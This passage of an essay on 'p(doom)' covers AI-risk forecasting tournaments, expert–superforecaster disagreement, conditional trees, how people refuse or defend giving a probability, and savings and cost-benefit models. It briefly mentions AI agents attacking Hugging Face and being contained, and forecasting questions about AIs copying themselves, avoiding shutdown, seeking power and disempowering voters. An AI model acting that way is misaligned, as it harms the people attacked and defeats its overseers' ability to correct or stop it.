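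The tournament's planners had foreseen that feedback on some questions would come too slowly to help. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wanted a new kind of tournament that would explore such questions while keeping people accountable for their short-term accuracy. A tournament can measure how well people forecast the next few years, and it can make them say which event they mean and by when, but no score available today can show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth about 2100.

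Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence, but one of the most interesting will help much more in choosing between the groups if the answer is yes. The institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, which is little reason to prefer either group.

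The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median forecast of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. They may still be too late, since another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

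Experts who underestimate AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. A forecaster who moves AGI from 2050 to 2035 should usually raise their estimate of the risk through 2040, but the risk through 2100 depends more on what happens once AGI exists. Even if AGI by 2070 were certain, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction would have been about 1%.

### Eight weeks with the other side

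Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament failed to change minds because many participants hadn't met the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by the effective altruism community.

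Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of time or understanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

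Even the small fall in the worried group's median is hard to interpret. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to a change in their view of the danger itself. If the sceptics had heard only about the five-point drop, they might have thought that their own arguments were working.

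The participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

An invented example shows why even a good question may do so little. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give a 50% chance that METR will report such a finding:

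| | If METR finds it | If it doesn't | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gap | 33.2 points | 14.8 points | 24 points |

The two possible gaps average 24 points, the same as the gap today. This always happens when two people agree on how likely the event is and one of them stays more worried whatever the answer. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* makes a similar point: if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

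The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants learned most from questions about whether researchers can align AI with human aims. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023. But it doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to find a particular set of abilities.

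The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median probability that at least one of these would happen was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

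So a large part of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong. Because the institute lengthened the period and widened the list of outcomes at the same time, we can't tell from its comparison how much each change contributed. One reader of the results put extinction at about a fifth of the total probability of extremely bad outcomes, and found the report's emphasis on it confusing.

The remaining difference was in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that when more intelligent species arrive, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Some sceptics were still alarmed by their own figures. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

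### Choosing the events to watch

The institute also looked for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of these events, with the revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

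The team turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one. The team used these ratings, along with some from colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose 13 questions for closer study.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question is by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. Write $c$ for the event, $\neg c$ for its not happening and $U$ for extinction. Then

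$$\text{share} = 1-\frac{P(c)\,H\big(P(U\mid c)\big)+P(\neg c)\,H\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\big)}{H\big(P(U)\big)}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures uncertainty. It is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%. An oracle who revealed whether AI would cause extinction would score 100%. A shocking event that nobody expects scores close to zero, because the forecaster will probably learn only that it didn't happen.

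Rosenberg and colleagues used the same kind of measure and gave two examples of fairly good questions. In the first, a worried forecaster whose probability of doom is 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which gives a share of about 5%. In the second, a sceptic at 1% gives another event a 20% chance, and would rise to 3.37% if it happened and drop to 0.41% if it didn't. That share is about 9%, although the sceptic would stay below 4% either way.

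The superforecasters' most informative question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments would respond ineffectively. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic powers away from people by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The same people also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the best of those scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because their users pick questions that interest them and aren't trying to predict extinction.

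The question about basic powers also ranked first among the worried experts for 2030. If the event it describes happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise from 0.25% to roughly 3%, and the experts' from about 17% to 32%. The experts' figure would go from 67 times the superforecasters' to about ten times, but the gap would grow from 17 to 29 percentage points, so the groups would converge only if compared by ratio.

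These rankings are fragile because there were only eight superforecasters, so one person's strong opinion could put a question near the top. For every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and they may react differently once they learn the answers.

Forecasting rules that looked precise in 2023 may not settle real cases either. One question was whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable an AI costing over $5 million because it had sought power, for instance by hacking. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the company moved to contain them, forecasters could argue about whether this event had already happened.

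McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in a tree to cause extinction. A tree can therefore help a government decide what to monitor, but like any ordinary conditional estimate, it doesn't show the effect of a policy. Trees are also useful in an argument. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's estimate to see what estimate results.

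### Counting the same evidence twice

Both groups in the 2023 study thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that people expected trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to surprising new information. Learning from other people in this way is sensible, but it causes trouble when everyone publishes the resulting estimates and somebody averages them.

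Suppose three forecasters, Petra, Ravi and Lena, have studied different evidence and privately put the risk at 50%, 20% and 5%. Petra publishes first. Ravi respects her, so he publishes the average of her figure and his own. Lena then averages both published figures with hers.

| | Private estimate | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Petra | 50% | 50% |
| Ravi | 20% | (50 + 20) / 2 = 35% |
| Lena | 5% | (50 + 35 + 5) / 3 = 30% |
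| Average | 25% | about 38% |

A journalist who averages the published figures gets 38%, although the three private estimates average 25%. Petra's evidence enters the total through her own figure, through Ravi's and through Lena's. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the private estimates in the order in which people spoke, the journalist's average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}a+\tfrac{2}{9}b+\tfrac{1}{9}c$$

so the first speaker has six times the influence of the last. If Lena had spoken first and Petra last, the same method would have given about 13%. Nobody in the story has been careless except the journalist, and even the journalist had no way of knowing, because each forecaster published only one number.

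The published figures also make experts seem to agree more than they do. They run from 30% to 50%, while the private ones run from 5% to 50%. A newcomer who sees three experts at 30% or more may conclude that hardly any informed person thinks the risk is small, and raise their own estimate before publishing it. People who average in their guesses about what colleagues think can add a further error, since Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

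The remedy is to publish two figures, an independent impression and one adjusted for other people's opinions, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2024. The first is the right figure for averaging many researchers' views, and the second shows what Hinton himself would act on. Surveys of machine-learning researchers collect answers separately, but respondents may already have adjusted their answers towards figures they had read.

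A tournament can limit how much forecasters influence one another by recording everyone's forecast before the discussion begins. That influence may have mattered little in the 2022 tournament, because so few people changed their forecasts. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% can't have been influenced much by each other. Forecasts within each group are less independent, since many superforecasters had been comparing forecasts with one another for years before the tournament.

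## Why some researchers and executives decline to give a number

More than a hundred people in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of human extinction from AI, but some people who know at least as much about AI refuse to do so in public. They might refuse because the outcome depends on what people do, because they have no reliable estimate, or because they think that no probability exists or that asking for one has bad social effects. Several of them give more than one reason.

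### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop swapping made-up dates for the arrival of AGI, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they started swapping p(doom) instead. He listed five objections to using p(doom) in a thread on X, which the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces. Replies to the post mention Greenblatt's Plans A and D, so it dates from 2025 or later, though the thread may be older.

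His first objection is that an estimate is only useful if it is conditional on some action. The second is that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. Speakers A and B, who both said 45% but disagreed about whether a treaty would help, illustrate both problems. One commenter compared p(doom) to an average. If two people tell each other that their average is seven, they'll assume they agree, although one may have averaged 6 and 8 and the other 1 and 13. Before they spoke, each at least knew they had no information about the other's numbers. The commenter thought data scientists usually avoid this mistake because they are used to asking about each other's data and models.

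Third, Yudkowsky thinks that forcing intuitions into numbers may "do violence to your own mind", so he avoids it. He raised a similar worry before p(doom) became popular, in the 2008 essay *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, which advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. One commenter wanted a longer defence, arguing that numbers are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Another replied that a number only summarises someone's thinking, as a concluding sentence summarises an essay, and that nobody improves an essay by rearranging the grammar of its last sentence. This commenter avoids numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the replies would be about the number.

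Both commenters have a point. Picking a percentage does little for someone who hasn't yet thought through the arguments, but a person whose beliefs imply 19% and whose gut feeling is 40% will discover the contradiction only by doing the calculation.

Fourth, Yudkowsky says that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to express the number meaningfully. A person is *calibrated* if, for example, about one in ten of the things they consider 10% likely actually happen. Training might have helped the college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI varied almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. But superforecasters already have this skill, so this is no reason for them to refuse. The skill also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of doom, because nobody knows whether skill at near-term questions carries over to distant ones.

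### The number as a group badge

Yudkowsky's fifth objection is that people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He thinks this makes it harder to consider the underlying factual questions without social pressure. In his view, people should answer those questions first and combine the answers into a guess only at the very end.

Isaac King made a similar complaint in *stop talking about p doom*, posted on 2 January 2024. He called the term a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to a group. He wrote that many people gave a high p(doom) to signal membership or start a conversation, and that people worried about AI celebrated when somebody powerful used the term. Opponents, he wrote, answered with the label "doomer", which lets them dismiss the whole group when one member makes a bad argument. King avoids the term entirely but still gives probabilities for precisely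 described events. He labelled the essay complete speculation, based partly on many arguments on Twitter.

One reader told King that believing AI may well kill everyone is a much stronger badge than the term, and easier to mock. King replied that people often react more to labels than to ideas, and gave the example of people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to donate to effective charities.

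A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread described how the badge could divide people further. People with a high p(doom) often say it's right to ignore anyone whose number is too low, and the reverse also happens. If both sides follow this advice, people hear mostly from those who already agree with them, and a newcomer with a middling estimate may have to choose a side.

Harford points out that forecasts also serve as small talk, attract attention and build reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success applying Newton's ideas to the economy, but made his name by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Only people with a low p(doom) could do the same, by citing each year that humanity survives as a successful forecast.

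Nobody has measured how often people use p(doom) to describe themselves rather than to make a forecast. Lina Khan, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%, is a clear example of the first use. But three of the 11 worried participants in the 2023 study treated the number as a forecast, and lowered it because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk.

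### Refusing for lack of a reliable estimate

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#475, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, 23 July 2025), saying that one "would imply a level of precision that is not there". Fridman had asked for his p(doom), defined as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which would include nuclear war, but Hassabis took the question to be about AI. He said the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, and that nobody knew how capable AI would become, how fast, or how easy it would be to control.

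Hassabis concluded that the only sensible approach was to proceed with cautious optimism, with perhaps ten times as much effort to define and reduce the risks. Listeners can't infer a rough estimate of the risk from this recommendation, because he can't decide for the whole world. In the earlier example, Omar's government should build superintelligence only if it puts the risk below 33%. Hassabis could share its values and think the risk was much higher, but still recommend going ahead with care if he expects rivals to build the technology anyway.

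Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave pretrial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman on 2 December 2025. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he was asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called this the right question. He said it was very difficult to give a percentage, partly because people don't understand how AI systems work, and he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% to be a best guess based on many things, including the likelihood of government regulation, so he recognised that it combined the danger with the response to it.

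Russell did give a number for the risk people would accept, about 1 in 100 million per year, or roughly 1 in a million over a century. If Acemoglu's 25% covers a century, it is 250,000 times as high. Russell can make this comparison without endorsing the 25%, because he only needs to argue that nobody has good reason to think the risk is close to the acceptable level. Like Price's argument about the space shuttle, his puts the burden of proof on whoever considers the technology safe enough.

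Russell also named Hassabis among the experts whose numbers are "all in this range", although Hassabis had publicly said four months earlier that he didn't have one. The two men had talked about the dangers of an AI race, so Russell may have been relying on a private conversation.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He described his reply on X, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes it. He declined because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and because he thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter more than they do. Yet in an interview that Palisade Research published in 2026, he put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. The two statements are compatible because a person can be confident that a risk is above some level without having a best estimate, and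 "at least 10%" was enough to make his point that the risk was absurdly high.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, a blog post of 16 October 2026, the British mathematician and Fields Medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he was far too uncertain to try to persuade anybody of a particular position on the risk. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

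He also admitted that he had avoided the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. Some people may prefer not to form an estimate because a high one would oblige them to act.

Gowers argued that the institute would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, because this would save more than eight million lives on average, or about 0.1% of the world's population. The calculation works for any p(doom) of at least 0.1%, since a smaller risk couldn't be cut by that much. If "0.1%" instead meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a person who put the risk at 10% would expect to save about 800,000 lives, and one who put it at 1% about 80,000.

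### Objections that better evidence wouldn't remove

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (18 September 2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen answers questions from an imaginary interviewer, because he thought a conventional essay would imply too much confidence. Asked for his probability of doom, he calls the concept badly misleading. He argues that people's choices can make doom almost inevitable within decades, even without superintelligence, or can make it extremely unlikely.

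He became frustrated with the term after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome. His argument is strongest against those people, because they can change the risk far more than a member of the public can.

Nielsen also thinks the number is mainly useful as marketing, because a respected person who gives a high or low figure can make others stop and think. He worries that concepts which are good for marketing but bad for understanding will eventually lead people to make collective mistakes. He has no strong feelings about the size of the risk, except that it's large enough to take very seriously. He does make a conditional forecast that people will probably build superintelligence within three decades unless there's a disaster or a major effort to slow down.

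Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are unreliable, and in the new introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they also object to the social effect of such numbers. They say the culture around p(doom) promotes a narrow view of AI safety that makes other safety work harder. They don't expect people who work on AI safety to stop quoting probabilities, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

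| Stated reason | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| The outcome depends on what people do | Nielsen, Yudkowsky |
| The speaker, or people in general, have no reliable estimate | Hassabis, Russell, Nanda, Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky |
| No probability exists | None of them |
| The number has bad social effects | King, Nanda, Nielsen, Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky |

None of these people denies that doom has a probability, as some followers of Popper and Deutsch might. Hassabis calls the probability "non-zero" and Russell compares it with an acceptable risk, so both assume that it exists. Yudkowsky comes closest to denying it when he objects to forcing intuitions into numbers, but he describes those intuitions as rough log-odds, which are a way of expressing probability.

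A person's reason for declining to give a number determines what would change their mind. If researchers found a reliable way to estimate the risk, Hassabis and Russell would have no reason left to refuse. Nielsen would still object that people's choices could change the result, and King would still object to the term.

The reasons people give publicly may not be their real motives. A chief executive may, for example, want to avoid the headlines that any percentage would attract. Hassabis didn't mention this concern, and Amodei gave his 25% anyway, so it may have played no part.

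A few statements from well-known people also can't show how many others agree. AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides a little evidence, since about 95% of its respondents put a number on the catastrophe question when their answers wouldn't be published under their names. But most of those invited didn't respond, and people who object to such numbers may have been less likely to take part.

### Refusing the number while holding a strong opinion

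A person who declines to give a number may still have a very definite view. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread couldn't understand why he objected to giving a probability of AI takeover, especially since he was very opinionated and, the commenter thought, overconfident. The commenter said it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate when discussing the risk.

Yudkowsky hardly hides his opinion, though. The book he wrote with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. If we take the title literally and ignore any danger from weaker AI, then

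$$P(D) = P(\text{built}) \times 1 + P(\text{not built}) \times 0 = P(\text{built})$$

His p(doom) would then equal the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, so he withholds only a forecast of what companies and governments will do. This is consistent with his first objection, that estimates should be conditional on action. Listeners learn much less from Hassabis's refusal, because he gave neither the chance that people build superintelligence nor the risk if they do.

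LessWrong user Orthonormal suggested that Yudkowsky had helped create the habit he was complaining about. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" had described humanity's chances of success as remote and measured them in log-odds, and Orthonormal thought people had predictably responded by swapping numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting for *changes* in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. The term "p(doom)" is older than the post.

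The mathematics supports Yudkowsky's reply. If $s$ is the probability that humanity survives, the log-odds of survival are

$$L = \log_2 \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Any work that doubles the odds of survival raises $L$ by 1, whatever the odds were before. Someone can therefore ask people to raise $L$ without revealing its current value. But the same increase has very different effects on the probability of survival:

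| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |

Someone deciding whether to give up another career to work on AI safety would want to know which row is closest to the truth. Yudkowsky's post gave no figure, but a reader who learned from it that the odds were remote would probably choose the first row.

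## The case for keeping a single unconditional number

Most defenders of p(doom) accept many of the complaints about it. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong essay, concedes that people mean different things by the number and copy one another's figures, and that the term isn't particularly worth spreading. Its writer still asks people for their number and gives one in return, about 80%. Defenders think even a crude single figure is useful for some purposes, such as starting a conversation or planning for old age.

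### Sorting people by their answers

Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, estimates that a guest's p(doom) gives him only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He is in effect asking whether the guest's figure lies between 10% and 90%. If everyone's did, he would agree that arguing over 30% versus 70% was a waste of a debate. But he says that more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and either dispute whether such probabilities make sense or give a figure like 0.1%. If exactly a third fall outside the range, the answer is worth 0.92 bits on average, which is close to his estimate.

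Shapira's main example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House. Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thought the debate became much clearer once they had given these figures, and that the figures largely explained why they wanted different policies.

Probability theory supports Shapira when the answer is extremely low. In the formula $P(D) = qa + (1-q)b$, $q$ is the chance of a strict agreement, and $a$ and $b$ are the risks with and without it. Since $qa$ can't be negative,

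$$b \le \frac{P(D)}{1-q}$$

Someone who puts the total probability of doom at 0.1% and the chance of an agreement at 50% can't consistently put the risk without an agreement above 0.2%. If they think an agreement is 90% likely, the limit is still only 1%. A very low total therefore usually means that the person thinks unchecked AI is fairly safe, unless they are almost certain that people will intervene. A total of 45% with a 30% chance of an agreement is much less informative, because the risk without an agreement could be anywhere from 21% to 64%.

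Very high estimates are harder to interpret. If an agreement would remove nearly all the risk, someone with a p(doom) above 90% can't think the chance of an agreement is much more than 10%. So a campaigner for limits on AI who says 90% must expect the campaign to fail, doubt that the limits would be enough, or have left the possibility of limits out of the estimate. Shapira doesn't say which applies to Tegmark.

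The measures people support also depend on how much risk they will accept. In the discussion of *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant alleged that people raise their p(doom) to near certainty to justify wanting regulation. Another, who had spent several years around the AI safety community, replied that people there often say even a 1%, 5% or 10% chance justifies taking the danger very seriously. Two people who hold that view may support the same measures even if one says 5% and the other 90%, but Shapira's question would put them in different groups.

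*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using the number to decide how to talk to people who build AI at leading companies. If someone says 80%, the conversation moves to what a person in their position should do. The paper treats an answer below 1% as a sign that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways", and the response is sometimes to explain the danger.

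Using the number to choose a topic is sensible, but the assumption about people below 1% is unsafe. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study knew the arguments well by the end, and their median estimate was still far below 1%. When Shapira described some figures as outside "the galaxy of saneness", a LessWrong reader made the related objection that whether someone is sane depends on how they form their beliefs, not on which beliefs they hold.

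### Saying how worried you are

Another argument for the number is that people use words to hide what they think, sometimes without meaning to. One LessWrong commenter described meeting people in AI safety who seem cheerful and never mention the danger, so listeners assume they are optimists, though some of them expect everyone to die. When asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. The commenter finds that asking for their p(doom) usually reveals what they believe, even when they first say they dislike the question.

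The commenter was replying to the 2026 essay that compared p(doom) to a husband's forecast of divorce. The essay argues that people hear "40%" as a clear statement and don't notice that they have different events in mind, whereas a listener who hears "I'm worried about AI risk" knows that it's vague. Another commenter thought that 50% was alarming whichever version of doom it referred to. That's a good answer when the probabilities being compared are far apart. A listener who can't tell whether "50%" refers to extinction or loss of control still learns that the speaker's estimate isn't 1%, which they couldn't learn from "high".

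Numbers can also mislead when a cautious speaker gives only a minimum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised this in 2021, in comments on a draft of Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. His example was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about the chance of *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) within twenty years. Karnofsky put it at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Bensinger could see why someone would state only a number that is easy to defend and high enough to justify acting. But he complained that readers never learn the writer's real estimate and anchor on the lowest number.

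People whose best guesses are 12%, 40% and 90% can all truthfully say "at least 10%". Evan Hubinger wrote *more than* 10% in his post, and the *Los Angeles Times* then asked in a headline whether there was really "a 10% chance". A reader could have mistaken his minimum for his best guess.

Bensinger also criticised 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. He believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10% for a narrower event. Rohin Shah offered to bet against this, and the two discussed settling it with a survey. Another participant later put the published estimates at about 3% and those of safety researchers at about 30%. This participant thought both figures were probably biased, because low numbers protect a writer's credibility and people who choose to work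 on AI safety are already worried.

Asking for a best guess doesn't remove the first of these biases. Bensinger suspected that some people begin with an estimate like 25% or 70%, worry about sounding like cranks, and then find reasons to say something between 1% and 10%. He admitted he was guessing at other people's motives. If he's right, an expert who would say "some risk" in public to avoid embarrassment may also say "5%" for the same reason. Anonymous surveys give people less reason to do this. Carlsmith replied that there is also a danger of exaggerating to be on the safe side, and that he had tried to avoid both.

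### The total that other estimates imply

Anyone who has estimated the risk under each response, and how likely each response is, has already committed to a total. If they won't say it aloud, they lose a way of checking their own beliefs. Rearranging the formula for $P(D)$ shows how the check works:

$$q = \frac{b - P(D)}{b - a}$$

Suppose a minister puts the risk at 10% with a strict agreement and 60% without one, and says her p(doom) is about 15%. These figures imply that the chance of an agreement, $q$, is 0.45/0.50, or about 90%. If she thinks the chance is nearer 30%, she has made a mistake. She might have taken the 15% from colleagues, or exaggerated the 60% to impress the cabinet. She would not have found the mistake if she had published only the two conditional figures.

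A listener can often work out roughly what unconditional probability a speaker has declined to give, as Bensinger's views in 2021 show. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated fields were about as hard to understand as GPT-3, and if nothing had already overturned the world order. He said he had no unconditional probability that felt as stable, but that the two conditions were probably both true. If "probably" meant at least 70%, his p(doom) was at least 0.70 × 0.95, or about 66%.

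He had a fair reason not to state a total, because he was much less sure of the conditions than of what would follow from them. The inferred 66% depends on a guess about what he meant by a high probability, and quoting it as his p(doom) would make him sound surer than he was. It would have been more informative to say "over 95% if these two things happen, and probably well over half overall".

A total works as a check only if the person estimates it separately from the other figures. If the minister had calculated hers from those figures, it would have matched them automatically. When a separate estimate differs from the calculated total, she still has to work out which one to change.

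Carlsmith's six premises produced a risk of about 5% by 2070. Bensinger thought this was so far from how the world looked that the method had probably gone wrong, and pointed out that a 5% estimate is as confident as a 95% one. Carlsmith replied that a low estimate of something true doesn't prove that the method was bad. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, it is reasonable to doubt his next one even if it later comes true. Carlsmith expected most people who rejected his total to disagree with the probabilities he gave the premises, in which case they should argue about those. That is a good reply, but Bensinger would have had less reason to suspect a problem without the 5% total.

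The commenter on Yudkowsky's thread called it crazy never to give an overall estimate of takeover risk, but considered forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive more important. So someone can accept the consistency argument and still give the overall estimate a minor place in the discussion.

### Planning a life around it

Most people can do almost nothing to change the outcome, so the unconditional number is the right one for them. A worker choosing how much to put into a pension can't choose whether the major powers sign an agreement. If the risk is 10% with an agreement and 60% without one, she needs the average of the two, weighted by how likely an agreement is.

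Shapira, in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, discusses how to live a good life if you think there's a 50% chance that civilisation ends by 2040. The effect on savings is easy to calculate. If $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe within $n$ years and the danger is the same each year, the yearly risk $h$ satisfies $(1-h)^n = 1-p$. Savings that grow at a rate $r$, and become worthless in a catastrophe, have an average return of $(1+r)(1-h)-1$. With $r$ at 5% and 14 years to go:

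| Chance that civilisation ends by 2040 | Risk per year | Average return on savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.75% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | about 0% |

A worker who puts the probability of doom at 1% can ignore it when saving for retirement, but one who puts it at 50% has much less reason to save. She should still save something, because she has a 50% chance of growing old and needing the money. The difference between 30% and 70% matters for this decision, although Shapira thinks it isn't worth debating.

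The calculation requires the probability of the right event by a given date. From a p(doom) of 50% with no deadline, she can't tell whether to expect trouble before or after she retires. If the figure includes futures in which AI rules and people survive, she also can't tell whether her savings will still buy anything. AI could raise the return on her shares or take her job without causing a catastrophe, so the probability of doom may not be the most important forecast for her pension.

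For people who work on AI risk, the exact total probability may not matter. A forecaster who commented on the 2026 essay realised that feeling hopeful or alarmed didn't change what they should do, as long as the probability was too high to leave the problem to others. They kept tracking the number anyway, partly from professional habit.

### The baseline in economic models

Economists need some probability of a catastrophe to calculate how much to spend on preventing it, which looks like a strong argument for having a single overall number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude from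 standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of distant generations.

How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. In slightly simplified notation, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-kx}$$

where $x$ is the share of GDP spent on reducing it each year for ten years, and $k$ measures how well the spending works. The other symbols are in the table, with the values that Jones uses as his starting point.

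| Quantity | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | 1% | The risk if nobody spends anything |
| $\varphi$ | 50% | The share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove |
| $\xi$ (which determines $k$) | 50% | The share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove |
| $\delta(x)$ | 0.67% | The risk that remains after the best level of spending |

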